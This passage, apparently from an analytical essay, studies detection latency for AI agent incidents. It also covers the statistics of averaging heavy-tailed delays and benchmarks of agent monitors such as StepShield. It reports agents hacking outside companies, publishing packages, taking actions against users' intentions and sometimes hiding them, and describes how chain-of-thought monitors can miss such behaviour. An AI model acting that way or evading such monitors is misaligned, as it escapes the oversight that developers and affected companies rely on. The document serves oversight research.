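The last column covers notification, which is easily confused with detection. Bot Mutiny puts the gap between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email at 84 days. For about the first 58 days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It then took about 26 more days to tell the government. Better monitors would shorten only the first period. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation first, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, so another day passed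 before anyone read it.

Outsiders often know only the notification date. Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks before it became public. The public date is therefore only an upper limit on when OpenAI found out, which may have been much earlier.

### What automated systems caught

Press coverage of the Hugging Face incident emphasized how late OpenAI detected it. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained. The dates support this for the break-in itself. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems eight days before the alert of 19 July, and Hugging Face had disclosed the incident three days before it.

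Automated systems helped detect some of these incidents. OpenAI's tools raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, although the 5 July alert came only after the agents had crashed the package store. An automated alert also exposed the AISI incident. At Hugging Face, detection relied substantially on the company's own AI-based defences, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. PyPI removed Claude's package automatically.

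These companies lacked a monitor that followed the agents themselves. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. It ran them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on the tests in this incident. AISI says its alert came from general security monitoring, not from a tool built to watch the evaluation as it ran. Anthropic lists real-time monitoring of its test logs among the measures that would have helped surface the problem sooner. The latencies in the table therefore show how long general security tools, outsiders and later searches took, and reveal little about how quickly a purpose-built agent monitor would have detected these incidents.

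The alert of 27 June shows that a monitor can work correctly without changing anything. The tool detected a real problem and responders correctly identified the cause, but the agents still had another week before the store crashed.

### OpenAI's 30-minute targets

OpenAI's figures for its routine monitoring are very short compared with delays of weeks and months. In March 2026 it described a monitor that reviewed its internal coding agents' sessions within 30 minutes of completion. In August it set a goal for its expanded chain-of-thought monitoring to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is a false positive.

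None of these times is measured from the onset of the incident. The March figure is measured from the end of the session. Suppose an agent begins work at 09:00, opens a file it has no permission to read at 09:10, and finishes at 17:00. A review at 17:25 is within the 30 minutes, but the detection latency is 8 hours and 15 minutes. The longest of Anthropic's runs involved 34 hours of work. Under the same rule, an unauthorised action in the first hour of a session that long could go unreviewed for 33 hours.

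OpenAI's August goal of 30 minutes counts from when the activity surfaces, so it leaves out the time the monitor took to notice it. If agents used a message board for two months before a monitor flagged it, and staff received a notice 20 minutes later, OpenAI would have met its goal. The delay between the monitor's flag and the notice to staff is worth measuring, but it is not comparable with the 11 or 68 days above.

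The rule about pausing may matter more. On 27 June, responders had confirmed what the agents were doing, so they could not have dismissed the alert as a false positive. If the rule had been in force and the alert had counted as severe enough, they would have been expected to pause the test. OpenAI is also working on infrastructure that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the page. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a similar fix after a break-in that began on a Saturday. Serious signals there now page a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

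OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring, if it had been running at the time, would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The breach began early on 11 July, so the page would have come by early on 10 July. Counted from 8 July, the detection latency would have been at most about two days, instead of the actual 11.

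This estimate is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans in their chains of thought, but OpenAI made it after the fact. For its retrospective reviews, OpenAI had improved its monitors' ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident, and monitors may do worse on behaviour that nobody has studied yet. Anthropic ran a comparable test on its own first three incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably. Its new chain-of-thought monitors, which review transcripts afterwards, would have missed the PyPI incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

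Paging staff also does not by itself halt the activity. OpenAI estimated when staff would have heard about it, and they had already heard about similar activity in late May and on 27 June.

### METR's catalogue of agent incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intentions. METR found 18 in its own tests of models' abilities. Another 24 come from public documents, mostly the reports Anthropic publishes with new models, and companies shared the other two anonymously.

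METR grades each incident on overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and deception, which covers the steps it took to avoid detection or hide what it had done. Twenty-five incidents involved some of both, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents if someone had applied it.

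That conclusion is about whether monitoring could have caught these agents, not how long it would have taken. The catalogue's page gives no onset or detection times. The deception score comes closest, since it partly reflects how hard an incident would have been to discover reliably, but an incident with a high score could still have a short latency if someone happened to check the same afternoon. Many of the public descriptions are brief, which METR says makes the incidents harder to grade. It would also make them harder to date. Even the long accounts published in 2026 often omit the date of onset or detection. Of the five cases in the table above, only AISI's has a day for both.

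METR judged more than 100 successful solutions in its own tests to be cheating, but listed only those that seemed most interesting on a quick review. It also can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

### Whether the latencies form a long tail

Without the wiki, five rough latencies remain: 3 days for AISI, 11 for OpenAI and Hugging Face, 58 for Medicare, about 100 for the earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents, and about 212 for its fourth. The last two are midpoints of ranges. The longest latency is about 70 times the shortest, which might reflect a heavy-tailed distribution like that of the software outage durations in VOID.

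But an exponential distribution could also produce this pattern. The five cases have a mean of 77 days and a median of 58. An exponential distribution with that mean has a median of 53, and more than a quarter of all sets of five drawn from it would include a case of 212 days or longer. The figures also depend on the start dates chosen. Counting the OpenAI incident from 12 May instead of 8 July raises the mean to 88 days and the median to 68.

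More cases like these would not necessarily show how detection latencies are distributed, because the disclosed incidents are probably a skewed sample. All of them come from training or testing rather than customer use, and most come from tests of hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. Short latencies are probably missing, since developers have little reason to write up a minor violation that a monitor caught within the hour. If developers included those cases, the median could fall to minutes while the longest latencies stayed the same, and the tail would look much heavier.

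The five are also not independent. The Medicare breach and both of Anthropic's discoveries came to light in reviews that followed the Hugging Face incident. If OpenAI's agents had not set off an alert on 19 July, all three might have gone undetected for longer, though how much longer is unknown.

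## Why the average of heavy-tailed times is unstable

The five agent latencies estimated from published accounts have a mean of 77 days. Without the longest of them, the mean would be 43 days. The usual guide to how far one can trust an average is its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary if one could draw a fresh set of incidents of the same size over and over:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

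Here *s* is the standard deviation of the latencies and *n* is the number of incidents. For the five cases, *s* is about 85 days, so the standard error is 38 days, half the mean.

Because of the square root, an overseer needs four times as many incidents to halve the error. The number needed for a given percentage error depends on how large *s* is compared with the mean. In an exponential distribution the two are equal, so 25 incidents give a standard error of 20% of the mean. In a heavy-tailed distribution *s* can be many times the mean, or infinite. *s* is also hard to estimate, because most small samples miss the rare long cases. These samples give too low a value for *s* and make the average look steadier than it is.

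### A lognormal example

In *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, Brooker (2026) imagines a web service whose recovery times have a median of 30 minutes and a 99th percentile of 600 minutes, and fits a lognormal distribution to them. Brooker chose the lognormal for convenience and doubts that it describes real recovery times well. If we treat these times as detection latencies, they make a fairly mild test case, because the lognormal's tail is much lighter than that of the power-line data.

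On a logarithmic scale, the 99th percentile of a lognormal distribution lies 2.326σ above the median. This fixes σ, and everything else follows from it:

$$\sigma = \frac{\ln(600/30)}{2.326} \approx 1.29$$

$$\text{mean} = 30\,e^{\sigma^2/2} \approx 69 \text{ minutes}$$

$$\frac{s}{\text{mean}} = \sqrt{e^{\sigma^2}-1} \approx 2.06$$

The standard deviation is therefore about 142 minutes. Roughly 74% of incidents end sooner than the average one. The share of all undetected time that falls in the longest fraction *p* of incidents is

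$$\Phi(\sigma - z_p)$$

where *z<sub>p</sub>* is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction *p* of the area to its right, and Φ gives the area to the left of a point. For the longest tenth of incidents, those over about 156 minutes, *z<sub>p</sub>* is 1.28. That is almost the same as σ, so the share is Φ(0), or one half. The longest 1% of incidents account for 15% of the time.

Suppose a developer has 25 incidents a month. The standard error of the monthly mean is 142/5, or 28 minutes, which is 41% of the mean. The monthly figure could easily be 40 or 97 minutes without any change in how well the monitors work. A single ten-hour incident adds 24 minutes to the monthly mean, and about 22% of months would include at least one incident that long.

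Suppose the developer then installs a monitor that shortens every latency by 10%, and compares the mean before and after. By the usual standard, the test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and should detect a real 10% improvement 80% of the time. The number of incidents needed in each period is about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.10^2}\left(\frac{s}{\text{mean}}\right)^2 \approx 6{,}700$$

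where 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and 80% requirements. At 25 incidents a month, each period would have to last more than 22 years. The table compares this with other distributions. The third row uses the σ of 2.43 fitted to restoration times for American power lines.

| Distribution | *s* ÷ mean | Standard error with 25 incidents | Incidents per period to detect a 10% improvement |
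|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 20% of the mean | 1,600 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.29 | 2.06 | 41% | 6,700 |
| Lognormal, σ = 2.43 | 19 | 380% | 570,000 |

(With a standard error of 380%, the formula is no longer a good guide to any actual sample. The figure of 570,000 mainly shows that the comparison is hopeless.)

The 10% change is hard to recognise partly because it is small, as well as because the latencies are heavy-tailed. Even with exponential latencies, the developer would need 1,600 incidents in each period, more than most companies will ever have. If a monitor halved every latency, about 170 incidents per period would be enough in the lognormal example, partly because the spread would halve as well.

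The developer could also compare the average logarithm of the latencies, which makes the longest incidents count for less. Detecting a 10% improvement would then require fewer incidents, about 2,300 per period. But this works best when every latency shrinks by the same proportion. If a new monitor sped up only the slowest detections, the average logarithm would barely change, even though those detections account for most of the undetected time.

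### When the variance is infinite

With a power law, even the standard error may not exist. The simplest case is the Pareto distribution, in which every incident lasts at least some minimum time *m* and

$$P(T>t) = \left(\frac{m}{t}\right)^{a} \quad\text{for } t \ge m$$

As with any power law, the mean is finite only if *a* is greater than 1. It is then

$$E[T] = m + \int_m^\infty \left(\frac{m}{t}\right)^{a} dt = \frac{a\,m}{a-1}$$

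The variance also requires the mean of the squared durations, which is

$$E[T^2] = m^2 + \int_m^\infty 2t\left(\frac{m}{t}\right)^{a} dt = \frac{a\,m^2}{a-2}$$

The extra factor of *t* makes the curve fall more slowly, so this integral is finite only if *a* is greater than 2. When *a* is 2 or less, the variance is infinite.

When *a* is between 1 and 2, the average does eventually settle on the true mean, but slowly. Its typical error shrinks in proportion to

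$$n^{-(1-1/a)}$$

instead of 1/√*n*. With *a* = 1.5, halving the error takes eight times as many incidents instead of four. The slopes of 1.6 to 1.9 that Ahmad and Dobson measured at American electricity distributors fall in this range. When *a* is below 1, the average keeps climbing as incidents come in. With the slope of 0.84 from the tail of the power-line data, ten times as many incidents would typically raise the average by about half. None of this would be obvious from a dashboard. Any actual list of latencies has a finite standard deviation, so software will always calculate a standard error, even where no true one exists.

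Lorin Hochstein, who writes the blog Surfing Complexity, simulated repair times by drawing them from the zeta distribution, a power law for whole numbers of minutes, with a true mean of 15 minutes. Each simulated month had 25 incidents. The monthly average was below 5 minutes in the first two months and rose to about 12 in the third. It then fell steadily until the eighth, stayed at or below 5 until the eleventh, and then rose sharply. A manager would probably have looked for a cause of the rise in month three and praised the team for the recovery, even though every repair time came from the same distribution.

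The simulated averages are so often far below 15 minutes because of the exponent. Hochstein searched for the value that would give a mean of 15 minutes and found one equivalent to *a* = 1.04 on the scale used here, just above the point where the mean becomes infinite. With that exponent, about 73% of the mean comes from incidents longer than 1,000 minutes. At 25 incidents a month, one that long would occur about once every seven and a half years, so the average the manager sees in a typical month leaves out most of what makes up the true mean.

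This is an extreme case, and the distribution Hochstein compares it with is extreme in the other direction. A Poisson distribution with a mean of 15 has a standard deviation of less than 4 minutes, so its monthly averages vary little. With exponential times, they would vary about four times as much. Hochstein also cites a result by Nassim Taleb that estimating the mean of one kind of power law, in which 20% of cases make up 80% of the total, takes over a billion times as many observations as estimating the mean of a bell curve. Real incident durations probably lie between these cases, which is a reason to run the simulation on real data.

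### Simulations with real incidents

Davidovič did this for software outages. Nash (2022) explains in *Rethinking Reliability* that the data came from Google and from other companies' status pages. In each case, Davidovič split a couple of hundred incidents into two halves and shortened the incidents in one half, as if the company had bought a product that worked. Davidovič then compared the mean durations of the two halves, and repeated the process many times with different random draws. This Monte Carlo simulation is useful here because it needs no assumption about whether durations are lognormal or follow a power law.

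Blameless' *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?* quotes the results for three companies:

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in 2019 | 173 | 103 | 609 |
| Runs in which MTTR appeared to get worse | 38% | 40% | 20% |
| Runs in which MTTR improved by at least 15 minutes | 49% | 50% | 64% |

The product always worked, but at Companies A and B the average got worse in about two runs out of five. Since about half the runs at those two companies showed a gain of 15 minutes or more, the true gain was probably around 15 minutes. Davidovič was willing to accept flukes in 10% of runs, and all three companies were far above that.

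Nash's team at VOID repeated the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. When they shortened incidents by 10%, MTTR appeared to get longer in a third of the runs, and in others it appeared to improve by much more than 10%. Nash says that for one company with thousands of incidents, the simulated changes clustered more closely around the correct value but were still sometimes wrong.

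The lognormal example gives similar results. If Davidovič's cut was also 10%, and each half contained half of a company's incidents from 2019, MTTR would appear to get worse in about 37%, 40% and 26% of runs. The first two figures are almost exactly what Davidovič found, and the third is somewhat too high. So moderately skewed durations and a year's worth of incidents are enough to explain why the average failed, without a power law.

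The agreement also casts doubt on a stronger claim from VOID's 2022 report. According to CSO, a security magazine, the report concluded that a 10% cut did not reliably reduce MTTR "regardless of sample size". This can't be true of every sample size if the variance is finite. In the lognormal example, with 2,000 incidents in each half, the half with the cut would have the higher average in only about 5% of runs. Nash's own example of the company with thousands of incidents fits this result better than the report's claim does.

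Davidovič also simulated companies where nothing had changed. According to the passage quoted in Surfing Complexity, many of these simulations would have convinced an observer that MTTR had become much shorter or much longer. Seeing a change where there was none may be the more common mistake in practice, since managers look at the monthly figure whether or not anyone has introduced a new product.

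People still use MTTR despite these findings. In Google's *This is Fine! with Colette Alexander and Clint Byrum* (2026), a podcast recorded at a conference for reliability engineers, both guests complain that a keynote speaker had brought it back. Byrum thinks Davidovič "killed it" and sends executives links to the study. The host points out that people still make decisions based on the number. The simulations justify ignoring small movements in MTTR, but they don't show that a very large change would go unnoticed. An overseer of AI agents would most want to know about a change that large, such as one from minutes to weeks.

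### Hochstein's argument from control charts

Hochstein has a broader objection, which does not depend on sample size. It comes from statistical process control, a method factories use to monitor quality. An engineer plots the measurements in order and draws upper and lower control limits based on how much the process normally varies. If the points stay within the limits, the process is under statistical control, and the engineer can improve it only by changing the process as a whole. Points outside the limits suggest that something exceptional has happened.

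In Surfing Complexity's *TTR* (2024), Hochstein quotes the statistician W. Edwards Deming, who wrote that means and standard deviations "serve no useful purpose for improvement" unless the data come from a process under statistical control. Hochstein argues that an incident is, more or less by definition, a time when a system is out of control, so resolution times can never be under statistical control and their mean is useless. How long an incident lasts may depend on whether one responder happens to remember a recent message, or whether the person who understands the system is on holiday.

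A year later, Hochstein tested this in Surfing Complexity on 591 Cloudflare incidents from 2025. Several points were above the upper control limit, including one minor incident that lasted about 18 days. Hochstein concluded that the mean had no predictive power, but warned that the results may be very unreliable because an outsider can't tell how the time Cloudflare marked an incident as resolved relates to when customers stopped having problems.

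The chart doesn't quite support the conclusion, because a stable process with a long tail can also produce points above the limit. Engineers commonly set the limits three standard deviations from the mean. In the lognormal example, the upper limit would be about 494 minutes, and 1.5% of incidents would exceed it. A sample of 591 would contain about nine such incidents even if the process never changed, while a bell curve would produce fewer than one on average. Points above the limit at Cloudflare could therefore mean that the process is unpredictable, or only that its durations are skewed. If they are only skewed, the mean still predicts the total time lost over a long enough period.

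A reader commenting on the original post raised a different objection, which is that time to resolve also measures the system of people, tools and procedures that responds to the incident, and that this system may be fairly stable even when the software is not. This applies even more to detection latency. A monitor that reads an agent's log every 30 minutes has a regular delay that an engineer could usefully chart, unlike the irregular time until an outsider happens to notice an agent on a website.

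### Medians, trimming and separate averages

In *What is MTTR?*, a guide from the database company ClickHouse, Brown agrees that small monthly changes in MTTR are mostly noise but thinks the average is still useful as a rough signal. Brown recommends splitting it by severity, reporting the median and the number of incidents alongside it, and judging it over quarters.

Waiting for a full quarter helps only a little. In the lognormal example, the average of a quarter's 75 incidents has a standard error of 24%, so two quarterly averages would have to differ by about 45 minutes, two thirds of the mean, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. As Nash points out, getting more data for an average of incidents requires more incidents. A full year of 300 incidents brings the standard error down to 12%, but by then the developer has probably changed its models, its monitors and the tasks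 it gives its agents.

The median is steadier than the mean, and much steadier for a power law, because its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* even when the variance is infinite. GitLab's "MTTR" is actually the median recovery time over the past 30 days. For milder distributions the gain is smaller. With 25 incidents in the lognormal example, the standard error is about 32% of the value for the median and 41% for the mean, and detecting a 10% improvement in the median would still take about 3,700 incidents per period. Nash likewise says that switching to the median does not make the changes detectable. As with the ten invented incidents, the median is steady partly because it doesn't depend on how long the longest latencies are.

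A trimmed mean leaves out the longest incidents. In the lognormal example, dropping the longest tenth lowers the mean from 69 minutes to 38 and excludes half of the undetected time. Brooker dislikes trimmed means because they discard the part of the distribution that affects customers most. Trimming makes sense if the longest values are recording errors, such as a ticket that someone forgot to close, but it would also remove real incidents, such as an agent that nobody noticed for ten days.

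Splitting by severity has a better justification, since mixing trivial and serious incidents can create a long tail by itself. Cloudflare's longest critical incident of 2025 lasted under eight hours, while its longest minor one lasted 18 days, so an average for critical incidents alone would probably be much steadier. But each group has fewer incidents. Suppose that 5 of the 25 monthly incidents in the example are severe. If their latencies are as spread out as the rest, the standard error of their mean is 92%. It would be as low as the 41% for all 25 only if the severe latencies varied less, relative to their mean, than an exponential distribution does.

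A narrower definition can also make the groups more alike. Brown describes how DORA, a research programme on software delivery, stopped tracking "time to restore service" in 2023 and began measuring recovery only from failed deployments that need immediate attention. An AI developer could similarly average the latencies of only one kind of violation, such as agents opening files they have no permission to read.

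Blameless also suggests separating incidents that a company found itself from those that customers reported. This could show where detection is slow, but the separate averages can hide a drop in the share of incidents the company finds itself. Suppose a monitor always takes 10 minutes to find the incidents it catches, and customers always take 10 days to report the ones it misses. If the monitor starts missing twice as many, neither average changes.

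Even a stable average would not show why a detection took a long time. Hochstein quotes the engineer John Allspaw's remark that a long resolution time could mean either a complex incident handled well or a simple one handled badly. Similarly, a three-day detection latency may reflect a careless overseer or an agent that hid its actions well.

### Frequent minor events and rare severe ones

Large AI developers may have one advantage over the companies in these studies, because they run so many agent sessions that they could record thousands of minor violations a month, such as an agent trying a command it isn't allowed to use. With 6,700 violations, and latencies like those in the lognormal example, the standard error would be about 2.5% of the mean. A developer could then use the average to tell whether a change to a monitor had made it slower or faster at catching minor violations.

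The average would stop being stable as soon as the developer added the severe incidents. Suppose that in one month a single agent breaks into another company's systems and nobody notices for 100 days, about as long as the earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents went unnoticed. Including it raises the average for all 6,701 incidents from 69 minutes to about 90. The increase is twelve times the standard error calculated from the minor incidents alone, and the monitors would appear to have become 30% slower at everything.

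Separating severe incidents keeps them from distorting the average for minor ones, but leaves the developer with very few severe cases to average. If there were four a year and their detection times followed the same mild lognormal distribution, the standard error of their yearly mean would be slightly larger than the mean itself.

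## Missed incidents and false alarms that the average leaves out

Mean detection latency covers only incidents that somebody eventually found. It leaves out incidents that nobody found and alerts that monitors raised on agents doing nothing wrong, and either omission can make poor oversight look fast.

### Two developers with the same 100 incidents

Suppose two AI developers each face the same 100 incidents in a year. Developer A finds 60 of them, each 10 minutes after onset, and never finds the rest. Developer B finds the same 60 just as fast, and its staff find 35 more a day after onset, when they review the previous day's logs.

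| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Found after 10 minutes | 60 | 60 |
| Found after a day | 0 | 35 |
| Never found | 40 | 5 |
| Mean latency of the incidents found | 10 min | 8 h 57 min |
| Median latency of the incidents found | 10 min | 10 min |
| Mean of all 100, counting 30 days for each one never found | 12 days | 1.9 days |

B finds every incident that A finds, just as quickly, and most of the ones A misses, yet its mean latency is 54 times as long. The median removes this disadvantage but doesn't reflect the 35 additional incidents B finds. B does better in the last row, which counts each missed incident as 30 days. The choice of 30 days hardly matters, because B does better with any value above one day.

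Now suppose A audits its old logs and finds 20 of its 40 missed incidents, each 90 days after onset. A's oversight has improved, but its MTTD rises from 10 minutes to 22.5 days. A manager whose bonus depended on MTTD would have a good reason not to order the audit. Anthropic's search of its past test runs, which found incidents several months old, is the kind of work that raises MTTD.

Tests of real monitors show how little the delay among detected cases can reveal about the rest. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tried out inexpensive monitors on 2,823 runs of AI agents, many with deliberately inserted faults. One check compares each tool's output with the forms that the tool can return. It caught 46% of the cases in which Dubey had corrupted the information reaching the agent, and flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs. Of its 218 catches, 215 came within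 one step of onset. A mean over those catches would be about one step or less, and would look the same if the check had caught 96% of the cases. (These were faults, not unauthorised actions, and most of the agents ran on small models.)

Itkin (2026) measured detection delay for language models writing text, not for agents, in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*. The delay is the number of tokens, or word fragments, between the start of a made-up passage and the alarm. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens on the passages they caught, but they caught fewer than a third. When Itkin accounted for the misses, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens, about five times as long.

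### Incidents still undetected when the data are collected

Medical researchers have a similar problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. They know only that the patient survived for at least a certain time, and call the case censored. An incident that nobody has detected by the time the data are collected is also censored, because only a lower limit on its latency is known. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) explain in *Survival Analysis Part I*, an introduction for cancer researchers, that censored times underestimate the true ones, and that researchers seldom report mean survival because the data are so skewed.

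Researchers usually estimate a survival curve instead, by the Kaplan–Meier method. Applied to detection, the curve gives the probability *S*(*t*) that an incident is still undetected at time *t* after onset. It changes only at times when someone detects an incident:

$$S(t_j) = S(t_{j-1})\left(1-\frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

Here *d<sub>j</sub>* is the number of incidents detected at time *t<sub>j</sub>*, and *n<sub>j</sub>* is the number still undetected and under observation just before then. A censored incident counts towards *n<sub>j</sub>* until observation of it ends.

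Suppose a developer stages ten harmless test incidents over three weeks, so it knows when each one began. Its monitors detect four after an hour, and one each after 1, 6 and 12 days. The other three, staged 3, 8 and 20 days ago, are still undetected.

| Time since onset | Undetected and under observation | Detected | Probability of still being undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 | 4 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
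| 1 day | 6 | 1 | 0.60 × 5/6 = 0.50 |
| 6 days | 4 | 1 | 0.50 × 3/4 = 0.375 |
| 12 days | 2 | 1 | 0.375 × 1/2 ≈ 0.19 |

At 6 days, *n* is 4 and not 5, because the incident staged three days ago has dropped out.

The estimated median is 1 day, where the curve reaches one half, while the median of the seven detected incidents is 1 hour. The mean of those seven is 2.7 days. The full mean is the area under the whole curve, and the area up to day 20 is already 6.9 days. Nobody can calculate the rest, because the curve stops at 0.19 and the data don't show how long the remaining incidents would take to detect. The last step is also very uncertain because it depends on two incidents.

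The method is valid only if censoring is unrelated to how long detection would have taken. Clark and colleagues give the example of patients who leave a trial because their condition is getting worse. The same problem would arise if a developer's staff called off staged incidents that the monitor seemed unable to find. The hardest cases would drop out early, and the curve would fall too fast.

Kaplan–Meier also suits the delay between detection and recognition, because every alert enters the records as soon as a monitor raises it. An alert that nobody has understood yet is a censored case. A team that leaves such alerts out of its average can improve the figure by never getting to the difficult ones.

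### Incidents nobody ever learns of

Real incidents usually enter a developer's records only after someone detects them. Developer A would have no list of its 40 missing incidents, so it could not mark them as censored. Statisticians call data like these right-truncated, and Kaplan–Meier cannot correct for the missing cases.

In *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024) distinguish censoring from truncation by how a case enters the data. If researchers enrol people when they are infected and wait for symptoms, those without symptoms yet are censored. If researchers learn of people only when symptoms appear, the slow cases are missing entirely, which is truncation. The resulting error can affect policy. They cite an analysis of early COVID-19 cases that estimated the mean time from infection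 to symptoms at 3.49 days without a correction for truncation and 4.69 days with it. To cover 99% of cases, quarantine would have to last 10 days under the first estimate and 14 days under the second.

Growth can make the error larger. Charniga and colleagues cite work showing that in a fast-growing epidemic, ignoring truncation can make the mean delay up to 50% too short. The same would happen to a developer whose agents cause more incidents every month. Most of the incidents it could detect today began recently, and detections with a long latency come from an earlier time with fewer incidents. If incidents grow at a rate *r* and the true latencies are exponential with mean *μ*, the mean latency of the incidents detected in any period is

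$$\frac{\mu}{1+r\mu}$$

If the true mean latency were 90 days and incidents doubled every 90 days, the developer would calculate a mean of about 53 days. If growth then stopped, the reported mean would gradually rise to 90 days with no change in the monitors.

Methods exist to correct for truncation, but truncated data can't always determine the true distribution, as *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) discusses. Suppose a developer has run agents for one year. Incidents that take longer than a year to detect can't be in its records, whether they make up 1% of the total or half. The records can show how latencies under a year are distributed, but not what share of all incidents have latencies that short. To learn that share, the developer needs information about incidents from a source other than its own detections.

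### StepShield and alerts that come too early

False alarms can also improve an average if a monitor raises one before the agent does anything wrong. The clearest evidence comes from StepShield, the collection of staged coding-agent runs by Felicia and colleagues. They based the runs on 127 incident patterns, such as data theft, destructive actions and hidden backdoors. Language models wrote the runs, each 3 to 20 steps long, and the instructions for a rogue run specified the step where the agent should depart from its task.

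The main test uses 216 runs from patterns the team held back while developing the monitors. Half are rogue, and half are clean runs of the same tasks. Each monitor receives one proposed step at a time, before the agent carries it out, and only its first alert counts.

Let *s<sub>r</sub>* be the first rogue step, *s<sub>d</sub>* the step of the monitor's first alert, and *D* the set of rogue runs with an alert. StepShield's mean delay, the Intervention Gap, is then

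$$\text{IG} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D}(s_d - s_r)$$

The Early Intervention Rate (EIR) is the share of those same runs in which the alert came at the first rogue step or up to three steps later. If an agent goes rogue at step 8, an alert at step 10 adds +2 to the sum for the gap and counts as early. An alert at step 3 adds −5 and does not count as early, because the agent had not yet gone rogue.

In the table, recall is the share of rogue runs that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean runs that it flags. The last column is EIR times recall, which is the share of all rogue runs that the monitor flags in time.

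| Monitor | Intervention Gap (steps) | Recall | False-positive rate | EIR | Flagged in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConstraintGuard (23 types of rule) | −5.3 | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 | 2% |
| StaticGuard (847 text patterns) | −5.0 | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | 20% |
| Coin flip, at a random step | −3.0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.12 | 6% |
| HybridGuard (patterns, then a model) | −2.7 | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 | 30% |
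| LLMJudge (GPT-4.1-mini) | −0.4 | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | 85% |

The rows run from the shortest mean delay to the longest. Ranking by mean delay makes the monitor that flags 2% of rogue runs in time the best and the one that flags 85% the worst, and it places the coin flip above LLMJudge.

An early alert is useful for stopping a run before harm occurs only if it is evidence that harm is coming. LLMJudge flags rogue runs 17 times as often as clean ones, but StaticGuard flags them only 1.1 times as often, and ConstraintGuard flags clean runs slightly more often than rogue ones. Anyone who stopped every run that StaticGuard flagged would also stop most of the harmless work.

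EIR has the same weakness as the mean because it covers only the runs that the monitor flagged. As the judge, OpenAI's o4-mini had an EIR of 0.97, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4.1-mini, but o4-mini's recall was 88%. Multiplying each EIR by the judge's recall shows that both flagged about 85% of rogue runs in time.

A false-positive rate matters more when rogue runs are rarer. In StepShield's larger test set, 8.1% of runs are rogue. At that rate, 60% of LLMJudge's alerts would be real, compared with 9% of StaticGuard's. If only one run in 1,000 were rogue, which seems closer to ordinary use, fewer than 2% of LLMJudge's alerts would be real. Staff facing 50 or more false alerts for every real one would probably start to ignore alerts. They would then take longer to recognize rogue runs, even though measured detection latency stayed the same.

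StepShield shows how badly mean delay can rank monitors, but its scores are a poor guide to how well monitors work on current agents. Its runs come from GPT-4o and Claude 3, and its judges are also old models. The runs average about 13 steps, whereas agents now work for hours. On a larger set of StepShield runs, LLMJudge's EIR fell from 0.71 on the shortest runs to 0.47 on the longest, so it might be lower still on the longer runs of current agents. In the main test, its EIR also varied by type of incident, from 1.00 for destructive actions to 0.72 for agents giving themselves extra permissions. Team members, rather than outside annotators, checked where the rogue behavior began in each run.

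The false-positive rates are the least certain figures. On the larger set, which uses the same templates as the development data, StaticGuard flagged 18.6% of clean runs and LLMJudge 36.4%, which reverses their ranking. Felicia and colleagues explain that they developed the detection patterns on those templates, which made the clean runs too easy for StaticGuard and too hard for LLMJudge. That is a good reason to distrust StaticGuard's better score, but it explains LLMJudge's worse score less well, since a general-purpose model should not depend so much on which templates the testers used.

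### Delay at a fixed false-alarm rate

Statisticians worked on this problem long before AI agents existed, in a field called quickest change detection. An observer receives a series of measurements whose distribution changes at an unknown moment, for example when a factory machine goes out of adjustment. The observer wants to raise an alarm soon after the change and rarely before it. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) notes that aiming for speed tends to make a procedure "trigger-happy", which describes StaticGuard well. Statisticians therefore compare delays only between procedures that meet the same limit on false alarms.

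In 1954 E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM. It keeps a running score:

$$W_n = \max\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ln\frac{f_1(X_n)}{f_0(X_n)}\right)$$

The fraction compares the likelihood of the latest observation *X<sub>n</sub>* after the change (*f*<sub>1</sub>) with its likelihood before (*f*<sub>0</sub>). Observations that look normal lower the score, but never below zero. Suspicious ones increase it, and the observer raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Many weak signs can therefore add up to an alarm even if none would justify one alone.

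The alarm threshold controls both missed incidents and false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the average of a noisy signal shifts slightly at observation 500. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raises the alarm 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would detect the shift sooner but cause a false alarm at observation 112.

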